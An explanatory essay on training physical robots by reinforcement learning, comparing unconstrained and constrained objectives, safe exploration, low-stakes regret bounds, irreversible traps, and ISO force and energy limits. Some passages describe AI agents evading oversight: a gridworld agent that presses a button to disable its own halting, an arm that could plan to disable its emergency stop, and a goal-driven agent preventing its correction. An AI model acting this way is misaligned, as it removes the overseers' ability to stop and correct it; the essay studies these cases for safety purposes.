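# Training robots by reinforcement learning in the real world: when it is safe without constraints, and when constraints are needed

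## What is real-world reinforcement learning, with and without constraints?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains machines by trial and error. The program that makes the decisions, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. RL has produced programs that play Go better than any human, and it can also train robots. Most of its successes have come from simulators, where a bad action does no physical harm. In real-world training, a physical robot tries the actions, and a bad one can break something or hurt someone.

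OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of software tools for measuring safety during training, illustrates the problem with a robot arm in a factory. The arm has to learn to assemble widgets without any initial instructions, so at first it may flail at random and could hit anyone working nearby. The remedies are simple for an arm that stays in one place. Its designers can put a barrier around it or shut it down when a person comes too close. OpenAI expected such remedies to fall short for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions. The designers of any learning robot therefore have to decide whether it can pursue reward alone or whether they must also limit the harm it does while learning.

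### How the arm learns

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real robot arm to press a computer memory card into its slot. The vocabulary of RL is easiest to learn from a setup like theirs.

The state is what the program observes at a given moment, here camera images and readings of the arm's position and motion. An action is the next movement it commands. The reward is a single number. Luo and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a finished task, so the reward was positive when the card was in and zero otherwise. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state, in practice a neural network. An episode is one attempt. After each episode, a person or a scripted motion puts everything back.

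Learning runs in a loop. The arm acts, and a computer stores each state, the action taken there and the reward that followed. The algorithm uses this record to estimate how much total reward each action is likely to lead to, then shifts the policy toward the actions with higher estimates. The arm then runs the revised policy and collects more experience. After an hour and a half of training, Luo and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% on the memory card. A policy trained only to imitate human operators, with the same amount of human data, reached 29%.

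That reward doesn't take a bystander's hand into account. A policy that knocks over a coffee cup before seating the card gets the same reward as one that seats the card without knocking anything over.

### Exploration

A robot arm has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them, because it can't find a better action if it only repeats its current best guess. The usual method is to add new random noise to the policy's commands at every time step. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the resulting jerky motion can damage a real robot's motors.

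In *Fade to...Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated arm with noise alone, as an untrained policy would, for 100 short episodes with each type of noise. When they drew the noise afresh at every step, the gripper's farthest excursion from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm. When the noise drifted slowly from one value to the next, the excursion averaged 61.4 cm, while a measure of jerk fell 19-fold. Drifting noise moves the arm farther because it keeps pushing in a similar direction for many steps, while independent jolts mostly cancel out. López and Cruz recommend moving toward the smoother noise, with good reason, because it speeds up learning and reduces wear, but their simulated tasks had no people in them. The smoother noise may well be more dangerous for a worker standing half a metre from the gripper.

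Noise matters most early in training. Once the policy can bring the card near the slot, noise only varies a movement that already more or less works, and the arm explores largely through what it has learned. Designers can reach this stage sooner by supplying examples. Luo and colleagues recorded 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task before training, and an operator could take over the arm whenever the policy made a mistake it might not recover from. The operator stepped in often at first and less as the policy improved. *WorldSample* (2026) describes a similar method for insertion and precision assembly, with 20 demonstrations per task and human intervention when necessary.

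A robot that explores from learned behaviour rarely flails, but it poses a different hazard. An arm that has learned to grip and push can push steadily in the wrong place for many steps in a row, which random twitching would almost never do.

### Two objectives

In unconstrained RL, the algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

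Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T the reward at the last step of the episode, and E the average over all the ways an episode can turn out when the arm follows π. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below one for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1, a card seated at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and a card seated at step 100 about 0.37. Discounting therefore favors seating the card sooner, unless something else in the problem penalizes speed.

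Constrained RL adds a second number. At each step the arm incurs a cost c, which the designers keep apart from the reward. It might be 1 whenever the arm touches anything other than the card and its slot, and 0 the rest of the time. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, proposed this as the standard way to formulate the problem:

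maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T]

The designers choose the limit d. If they set it at 0.1, the arm may average no more than one step of forbidden contact in every ten episodes, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the most reward among those that meet this limit. An agent that maximises reward alone will cause any amount of harm if doing so earns enough extra reward, whereas the constraint rules out any policy whose average exceeds d, however much reward it earns.

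Designers can sometimes get the same result as a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful policy for the arm seats the card in 70% of episodes and averages 0.01 collisions per episode, while a hasty one seats it in 95% and averages 0.5. If a seated card earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.2, the careful policy scores about 0.70 and the hasty one 0.85, so training favors the hasty policy. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 0.69 and 0.45, and training favors the careful one. The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.51, which designers can't calculate before training because it depends on success and collision rates that they can learn only through training. A limit of d = 0.05 collisions per episode rules out the hasty policy whatever the rewards are.

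Ray and colleagues argue for constraints mainly because it is hard to choose the right penalty for unsafe behaviour. The agent learns to act unsafely if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. With a constraint, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy meets it.

One weakness of this argument, which Ray and colleagues discuss, is that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. For example, a cost that counts contact between the arm and other objects misses a card that flies out of the gripper and hits someone. Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for any unsafe interaction, however gentle or violent. Critics therefore argue that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that prohibitions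 should be easier to reuse than goals, because a cost for striking a person applies to every job the arm does, while a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next. That seems right for the factory arm, where the worst outcomes are few and easy to name. But Ray and colleagues offered it as a conjecture, and prohibitions cover only the harms that designers have thought of.

"Unconstrained" describes only the objective, and a robot trained this way can still be fairly tightly restricted in what it does. Luo and colleagues trained an arm to maximise reward with no separate limit on cost, but they built its low-level controller to be safe enough for random actions, and a person stood by to take over. *RL-100* (2025) notes that experiments with this system and its predecessor typically also restricted the arm's movements, for instance by limiting wrist rotation. *One Demonstration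 Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed geometric rules instead of constrained RL to keep exploration safe.

### Harm during training and harm after deployment

The arm can do damage both while it is learning and later, when it works on the line with a finished policy. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides its survey of the field in the same way, into safe exploration and safe execution. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also uses a robot arm as its example. The arm should not collide with itself or nearby objects, or exceed the torque limits on its joints, and safe exploration is the problem of making it respect these constraints during "the initial learning period" as well as in normal operation.

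Success during training implies little about success afterwards, and vice versa. López and Cruz remove exploration noise when they evaluate the policy, so the arm moves differently in testing than it did in training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the finished policy's average cost and the cost rate over all of training, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. For example, an arm might train for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, making 500 steps of forbidden contact early on and none by the end. Its final policy satisfies any limit, but its cost rate over training is 500 divided by 100,000, or 0.005 per step. That is 0.5 per episode, five times a limit of 0.1 per episode. The 500 contacts would not matter in a simulator but would be a serious problem beside an assembly line.

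Constrained RL in the full sense aims to stay within the limit in both phases. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies the same limit d when collecting training data and in the tests afterwards. An algorithm may not stay within the limit while it is still learning, even though the formula requires it.

How much real-world training damages the parts a robot handles depends heavily on the setup. *ATG-MoE* (2026), which favours learning assembly from demonstrations, warns that precision assembly leaves very little tolerance for physical trial and error. But when Luo and colleagues ran their trained policies through a whole motherboard assembly, the computer booted, so the delicate parts had survived training with a careful controller and a person watching.

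Deployment can be riskier than training, because a person may be watching with a hand on the controls during training, and afterwards often nobody is. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trains a real arm on gear assembly and plug insertion with human help, but evaluates the final policies without any intervention, which is closer to how a deployed arm would run. The boundary between the phases is also becoming less clear. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes a start-up developing robots that workers teach in the workplace by showing them a task, watching them try it, and correcting them on the spot. When a robot keeps learning while it works, exploration and deployment happen at the same time and near the same people.

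### Three meanings of capability

The harm a robot can do in either phase depends on its capability, a term that covers three things that can vary separately.

The usual test scores measure skill at the task. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success and what they call super-human cycle times on almost all of their tasks, most of which needed between one and two and a half hours of real-world training. "Superhuman" here means better than competent people at a particular task, and "sub-human" means worse. Neither word refers to physical strength, and an arm that seats memory cards faster than any technician can still be small and fairly weak.

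A robot can be physically powerful without being skilled. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, described a video of a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid robot, flailing out of control while it hung from a crane during a test. The whole apparatus crashed to the ground and narrowly missed the technicians. Nobody had independently verified the clip, and there was no sign that the robot was learning by RL when it malfunctioned. Still, the video illustrates what an untrained policy could do when controlling a powerful robot.

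A factory arm that can plan and affect its own training is harder to picture. Leike and colleagues built small examples of these abilities in simple grid worlds. In one, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal, and a square on its path halts it half the time to protect the workers there. The agent can disable the halting by pressing a button. The detour to the button reduces the reward slightly, but being halted reduces it much more, so the policy with the highest reward presses the button. In another, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, which raises its exploration rate so that it then acts at random most of the time.

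These toy agents need no foresight to do such things. They find the button by trial and error, and the reward reinforces the behavior. The factory equivalent is a robot arm that can reach its own emergency stop. An agent that could plan might work out the advantage of disabling the stop without ever having touched it, so its supervisors would have no clumsy early attempts to notice.

Greater skill does not by itself make a robot arm more dangerous, and may make it less so, while a clumsy robot can be very dangerous if it is strong. Anyone who bases the choice of training method on capability therefore has to specify which ability is growing. According to one influential view that does base the choice on capability, unconstrained RL in the real world is acceptable only while the robot is unable to cause serious damage, and designers need other ways to train it as its abilities grow toward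 and past the human level.

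## Why should the capacity for damage decide the method?

This view appeared in a short exchange about *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for AI safety researchers. The proposal was to occasionally give simulated agents extra abilities during training, such as teleporting across a grid or moving the coin they had to collect. The hope was that an agent able to reach any outcome directly would learn the goal its designers intended rather than something that merely tended to accompany it. A reader asked whether the method could work on a physical robot with deliberately weakened hardware. One of the proposers replied that if people were confident a sub-human robot would do no damage, they could just train it by ordinary RL, but that a superhuman robot was different because it might remake the world to suit its goal during training.

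The reply was only a few sentences long and didn't argue the point. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but work on safe exploration contains the parts:

1. A learner with no prior knowledge of a danger has to try a bad action, or something like it, to learn that it is bad.
2. A robot that learns by trial and error will therefore make mistakes, and nobody can count on it to avoid the worst ones within its reach.
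3. Designers can accept mistakes that someone can repair or pay for. They can't accept catastrophes, meaning outcomes that are unacceptable even once.
4. So designers should let a robot learn from reward alone only if its worst mistake would not be a catastrophe.

Whether a robot needs constraints during training depends on its capacity for damage, which is the worst harm it could do in its actual setting before someone or something stops it. A robot arm can do less damage behind a barrier than beside a worker.

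### Why a learner makes mistakes

The first premise comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) and concerns model-free agents, which learn from experience how good each action is without building a model to predict what the action will do. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one and received a bad reward. For example, an arm learning to seat memory cards treats the spot where a technician rests a hand like any other spot until it has hit something there and the hit has lowered its reward.

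Prior knowledge weakens this premise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, and who needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. Designers can program such knowledge into a robot by hand, for instance by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The premise is therefore fairly weak for an arm bolted to a bench, and much stronger for a search-and-rescue robot, whose designers could never list every way it might fail.

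Making a mistake once may not be enough to learn from it. Saunders and colleagues defined one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen. For one group of agents, a person blocked catastrophes at first and then stopped, leaving only a penalty. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the rate of catastrophes seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

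In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. Its neural network keeps changing as it trains on other things, so its estimate of the danger drifts and the agent eventually goes back. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that on toy problems the deep Q-network, then a standard algorithm, also kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it went on learning. These were small networks playing simple games a decade ago, so their accident rates reveal little about a modern robot. But the results undermine the hope that one bad accident will teach a robot to be safe from then on.

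*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much bleaker theoretical result. It concerns agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could in principle simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. With probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or become incapacitated, which the paper takes to mean losing the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever.

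The core of the proof is that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after ten attempts. In some possible world, identical to the real one so far, the eleventh attempt leads to perfect reward forever. The agent would do badly in that world, so an agent guaranteed to do well in every possible world must make the eleventh attempt and, by the same reasoning, every later one. Now suppose that one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly concludes that an agent with this guarantee must explore every trap, because any of them might contain treasure.

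A robot can sensibly leave some actions untried if it gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues mention in their 2020 paper that one of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and so never ruled it out. They also describe an agent that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it will give 0 forever. With a discount of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth about 0.59, which is more than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

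Catastrophic mistakes are therefore certain only for an agent required to find the best policy in every possible world. A cautious agent with good initial beliefs might avoid them altogether. But someone has to supply those beliefs, because a neural network that starts from random parameters contains no information about hazards such as injuring a technician's hand.

### From the number of accidents to their size

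An ordinary learning robot is almost certain to have accidents during training. Suppose an arm takes 100,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. The expected number of accidents is 10, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. If each accident breaks a $50 part, the expected damage is $500, which a factory would willingly pay for a useful policy. If each accident seriously injures someone, the training is intolerable, even though the algorithm, reward and accident rate are the same.

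Suppose the designers make the arm a hundred times safer, so that the chance of an accident is one in a million per action. The expected cost of broken parts falls to $5, but training one policy still carries a nearly 10% chance of at least one serious injury. A company that trained 20 such arms would expect to injure two people.

Researchers in the field draw a similar distinction. Saunders and colleagues consider it tolerable for a car to drive slowly while it learns, but unacceptable for it to hit a pedestrian, even at the start. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) permits sub-optimal actions during learning but forbids catastrophic ones, because catastrophes are orders of magnitude worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes bounded exploration, in which an agent can act freely in any region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited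 harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Limits on force and energy might give a robot arm similar freedom.

The capacity for damage should decide the method when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an accident, as is the case early in training. Capacity alone doesn't seem to be a sufficient test, because people accept cars and lifts that could kill them when fatal failures are rare enough. "Unacceptable even once" also seems too strict if it forbids a one-in-a-billion risk. But this doesn't justify training a dangerous robot without constraints. Engineers know how often lifts fail because they understand the mechanism and have long records. A robot's policy changes after every batch of experience, so its designers would have to run the training to find out the accident rate. They can, however,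 estimate the worst case beforehand from the arm's mass and speed and what is within its reach.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a mathematical version of the argument that training without constraints is safe when little damage is possible. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If it starts to behave badly, they can correct it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano was writing about AI systems in general, but his definition fits a learning robot arm well.

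Suppose the arm makes T decisions. For the decision at step t, let U_t(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the arm chooses action y now and acts as its designers would want from then on. Two further numbers describe the stakes:

- ρ is the most that a single decision can matter, meaning the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two actions y and y′.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The designers can train the arm on everything up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k.

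The goal is to keep regret, the total loss compared with an arm that acts well from the start, to at most O(ρk√T), where the O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The square root makes this bound valuable. If the arm makes four times as many decisions, the limit on its total loss only doubles, so the limit on its average loss per decision halves.

Christiano sketched a proof for k = 1. Let y_t be the action the arm actually takes at step t, and y*_t the action that a well-behaved arm would take in the same position. The proof rests on the identity

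U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)

Both sides describe the same future, in which the arm has just taken its actual action y_t and will act well from the next step on. This lets the total loss break up into one piece per decision:

U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = the sum over all t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

For example, suppose perfect behaviour over three decisions would be worth $100. After the arm's first decision, the most it can still achieve is $99. The second decision loses nothing, and the third brings the total down to $97. The losses of $1, $0 and $2 add up to the $3 difference between the ideal $100 and the actual $97.

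Each piece is at most ρ, so the total can't exceed ρT. To tighten this bound to the order of ρ√T, Christiano used a standard result about stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. After each decision, the method adjusts the network a little in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The result requires the loss to be convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl, so steps downhill always lead toward the bottom). It also compares the learner with one fixed policy. Christiano expected essentially the same argument to work for longer delays.

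Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is only a heuristic for the networks that control real robots. Christiano acknowledged this, but argued that if training can't find the best network, the same difficulty also limits the well-behaved network used for comparison, so the gap between them may stay small. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and he said he would change his mind if others weren't.

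The sketch also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the designers can compute U_t exactly and train on it. They can't, if only because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano made the assumption deliberately, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing disasters. He therefore claims only that ordinary RL with continual retraining is enough if the objective is good and the stakes are low.

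The bound depends heavily on ρ. Ignoring constants, suppose an arm's worst single decision costs $1, the delay is 100 decisions, and the arm makes a million decisions in total. The bound is 1 × 100 × √1,000,000, or $100,000. That is 10 cents per decision, a tenth of what the arm would lose if it made the worst choice every time. If the worst decision instead costs $5 million, perhaps because it could maim someone, the bound becomes $500 billion, which is too high to be useful to a factory.

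A longer run can't make up for high stakes. At ten decisions per second, the $1 arm reaches an average loss of 10 cents per decision after about 28 hours. By the same formula, the $5 million arm would need 25 billion billion decisions, or about 79 billion years, to reach that average.

The delay before retraining also matters. If the designers retrain the arm only after an eight-hour shift, k is 288,000, and the bound for a million decisions is $288 million even when each costs at most $1. The arm could lose at most $1 million, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Once the designers freeze the policy and stop retraining, there is no k, and the bound doesn't apply. Small decisions made quickly can add up to a large loss before anyone intervenes. In August 2012, automated programs at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day. A robot's capacity for damage therefore depends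 on how quickly people can respond as well as on the strength of its motors.

Low stakes also require that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from the people in charge of it. This condition is hard to meet for an agent like the one in Leike and colleagues' grid world, which learned to press a button that kept it from being halted. Pressing a button takes almost no force, but the decision to press it has a very large ρ if it disables the correction the bound relies on.

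### Why a trap defeats the bound

A trap is a state from which the agent or its surroundings can't recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) showed with a two-state example that traps make any such bound impossible unless the agent knows something in advance. The agent starts in state s₁, where it stays and receives a reward of 1 each time it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to s₂, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does.

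The agent can't know in advance to avoid b, because there is a second possible world in which a and b have swapped roles, and the two worlds look the same until the agent acts. If its first action is a, it does perfectly in one world and loses everything in the other. If it chooses by coin flip, its expected loss in each world is half the total reward. Over a million steps that is 500,000, whereas a loss that grew like √T would be around 1,000. The first action reveals which world the agent is in, but if that action was wrong, it is too late to recover the lost reward.

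This is consistent with Christiano's bound. In the trap example, the agent can lose all the reward it would have received with its first decision, so ρ is as large as T. With T = 1,000,000 and k = 1, the bound is a billion, a thousand times more than the agent could lose. The low-stakes assumption excludes traps that the agent can fall into within a few decisions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the same difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can't neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, but can't risk it either, because it might lead to disaster. According to the paper, most researchers get around the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and a few let it ask a mentor for help.

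The assumption that every error is recoverable often holds for a small robot at a bench, such as Luo and colleagues' arm, where someone could replace a broken memory card. But resetting a robot can't heal a crushed hand. As Plaut and colleagues put it, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Kosoy points out that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Neither kind is suitable for surgery or for a spaceship if simulation can't reproduce the real conditions closely enough.

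This problem is easy to miss in some guarantees because of how they define success. Researchers can compare the agent with the best policy from its current state rather than from its starting state. An agent in a trap then counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would be better. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in Hell passes this test. A buyer who reads that a robot's learning algorithm is "asymptotically optimal" should therefore not assume that the robot will avoid irreversible damage while it learns.

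### When random exploration is safe

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a related point about ε-greedy exploration, the simplest kind, in which the agent follows its policy most of the time and takes a random action with some small probability ε. He argued that if the policy is safe when it isn't exploring, exploration is safe on average as long as the environment is safe on average, and that this is a standard engineering question.

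With ε at 5%, an arm takes about 5,000 random actions out of 100,000. If one random action in 500 breaks a part, they break about 10 parts. An engineer can reduce that number by clearing the bench or slowing the arm down. Because random actions aren't directed at a goal, the engineer only needs to know what they do in that workspace, not what the arm has learned.

Hubinger's claim is only about the average. A low average is not enough if a single twitch can maim someone, and critics pointed out at the time that ε-greedy agents can fall into traps. The claim therefore holds in roughly the same situations as Christiano's, where no single action matters much.

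Hubinger also thought that the claim fails once the agent learns how to explore. A single network then decides both how to do the task and what to investigate, so engineers have no separate non-exploring policy to check first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent coherently pursuing a bad policy over a long period may do more harm than one acting randomly. Engineers have to consider the worst that a robot exploring with a purpose could do, because its typical behaviour under random noise is no longer a good guide.

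### Harms that a limit on single mistakes can miss

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that considering mistakes one at a time, as above, is inadequate for advanced agents. Developers can recognise and exclude individual harmful actions, and a combination of a few harmless ones is probably still low-risk, but nobody can be certain that this remains true of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised to work together. The paper proposes regulating agents according to how far they operate autonomously, and prohibiting sequences of actions long enough to carry an existential risk.

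The low-stakes bound works well for harms that simply add up. If each clumsy movement causes 50 cents of wear, 100,000 of them cost $50,000, and retraining can reduce the number as long as the objective counts wear. The bound works less well for harms that build toward a breaking point. Suppose an arm occasionally knocks a metal bracket, and each knock loosens it slightly. The early knocks hardly matter, because the arm could stop and the bracket would hold. But once the bracket is almost off, the next knock drops it on someone's foot. A setting can therefore stop being low-stakes without any change in the robot. Designers will miss this if they measure only the most damage a first mistake could do, although regular inspection would catch a loose bracket. It is harder to think of an inspection that would catch a harmful plan spread over a million harmless-looking steps.

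Retraining can't correct a mistake that nobody notices, because the mistake never enters the data. Suppose an arm handles 1,000 circuit boards a day and weakens one in a hundred, so that they fail six months later. By the time the first complaints arrive, it has weakened about 1,800 boards. Each board is cheap, and the arm's capacity for damage looked tiny when the designers thought only about collisions. The definition covers this case, since it includes all the harm done before someone stops the robot, but only if the designers ask how long that would take. Christiano himself raised a larger version of this worry. He thought that even if the world had so many safeguards that every big change had to happen slowly, AI could make things worse in a thousand tiny steps that people don't understand.

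A robot may also do harm because its reward is wrong, rather than because it is still learning. *13.10 Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a delivery robot rewarded for being as quick as possible. The best policy for that reward may involve spilling coffee on the carpet or running over a cat. An exploring robot does such things less often as it learns, but this one does them more reliably. If its finished policy spills coffee on one trip in a hundred because slowing down would take too much time, it will cause 10,000 spills in a million trips and 100,000 in ten million. The harm grows in proportion to T rather than its square root, because the robot is optimising something other than what the bound measures.

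The capacity for damage still limits how bad each of these incidents can be. A small, slow delivery robot with a faulty reward will ruin carpets until someone fixes the reward, but its owner can afford the damage. So there is still a case for training weak robots without constraints, though the owner no longer has any assurance that more training will make things better.

For a superhuman agent, a wrong goal is a bigger worry than clumsy exploration. The fear in the 2022 exchange was of an agent that would turn the whole world into gold, and it would do so knowingly and competently in pursuit of its goal. Someone can correct the delivery robot after it ruins its first carpet, but an agent that understood its situation might prevent the correction, even if its motors were too weak to hurt anyone.

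## When is a robot unable to cause serious damage?

Before any learning starts, engineers can estimate most of the damage that today's robots could do. They need to know how heavy the moving parts are, how fast they go, how hard the motors can push, what the robot is holding, who is within reach, and how soon someone or something can stop it.

### Energy

A body of mass m moving at speed v carries a kinetic energy of ½mv², measured in joules (J). A body that falls from a height h releases mgh, where g is 9.81 m/s². Three invented but realistic robots differ enormously:

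| Robot | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with 1 kg of moving parts, at 0.25 m/s | ½ × 1 × 0.25² | 0.03 J |
| 12 kg four-legged robot falling 0.3 m | 12 × 9.81 × 0.3 | 35 J |
| 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass falls 0.8 m | 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 | 550 J |

The four-legged robot releases about as much energy as a 3.6 kg dumbbell dropped from one metre, which could break a toe. The humanoid only has to fall over to release more than 17,000 times as much energy as the arm carries. Speed adds energy faster than mass does, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If the same humanoid ran at 10 m/s, it would have 3,500 J of kinetic energy.

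The injury also depends on how widely the energy spreads. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international safety standards for robots. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact between people and moving machine parts, sets a limit of 0.18 J per square centimetre for the mildest class of impacts. The arm stays well below that even if all its energy goes into 0.8 cm², the smallest contact area in the draft. To stay within the limit, the humanoid would have to spread its 550 J evenly over a square 55 cm on each side, but a falling robot is more likely to land on someone with an elbow or a knee.

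### Force and pressure

A slow arm with little kinetic energy can still crush a hand by pinning it against a table. The hand can't move away, and the motors keep pushing until the arm lets go. Engineers therefore treat clamping separately from a free impact, in which the person's body can recoil. According to a speaker in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, people can tolerate much more force in a brief bump than when clamped.

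ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits for both kinds of contact. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the full table of these limits. Forces are in newtons (N), and one newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams.

| Body region | Clamping force | Force in a free impact | Clamping pressure |
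|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no value | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. There is no limit for free impacts to the face because designers are supposed to arrange the workspace so that the robot can't hit anyone's head.

These limits are far below the level of serious injury. The pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure became painful. They are set at the third quartile, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even injuries that doctors would grade as minor. A robot that stays within these limits can therefore hurt someone slightly by touching them, but not maim them. A robot that exceeds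 the limits may or may not be able to do serious harm.

The numbers are somewhat provisional. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, volunteer studies had verified some of the values, while others rested only on the literature. Work on a successor to the specification began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

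Engineers can use the table to judge the three robots above. DGUV recommends measuring impacts with a device whose spring imitates the part of the body being hit. For the chest, the spring has a stiffness k of 25 N per millimetre. If a robot puts all its energy E into this spring, the peak force is √(2kE). The arm's peak force is about 40 N, well within the limit of 280 N. The four-legged robot reaches about 1,330 N, nearly five times the limit. For the humanoid, the formula gives 5,200 N, but the spring would have to compress by 21 cm, which is about the depth of an adult's chest, so the ribs would break first. All three figures overestimate the force in most real collisions, because the person would move and part of the energy would go elsewhere.

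### Robots that are weak by construction

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain a new category in it, called Class I, for robots with little capacity to injure anyone. A robot belongs to Class I only if it meets three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less
- the tool end of the arm can't exceed 250 mm/s
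- the arm can't push with more than 50 N

The force limit is lower than the clamping limit for any part of the body. Even if the arm applies its maximum allowed force to half a square centimetre, the smallest contact area in the test, the pressure is 100 N/cm², which is below the lowest pain limit in DGUV's table.

Manufacturers have to measure the most the arm can do without relying on any safety function to limit it. That makes the category very useful for deciding how to train a robot, because the limits hold for every policy the arm might learn, and designers don't have to predict which one that will be. A neural network with random parameters may send absurd commands, but it can't make a Class I arm push harder than its motors allow.

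Every other industrial robot belongs to Class II. Many of these are safe in practice, but their safety depends on sensors and software that limit speed and force, and those can fail. According to Ferraro and colleagues, one way to satisfy the new standard is to keep the rate of dangerous failures in these functions below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. The requirements for Class I are looser because a failure can do less harm.

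Even a Class I arm can be dangerous in some settings, because the classification covers only the bare arm, without the gripper or anything in it. At a conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a "wimpy" robot would be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife. If the arm presses a blade tip of one square millimetre against someone with a force of 50 N, the pressure is 5,000 N/cm², about 17 times the highest limit for a finger. Heavy objects also add energy, so an arm with 1 kg of moving parts carries six times as much at the same speed when it holds a 5 kg casting. DGUV considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for robots that work without a fence.

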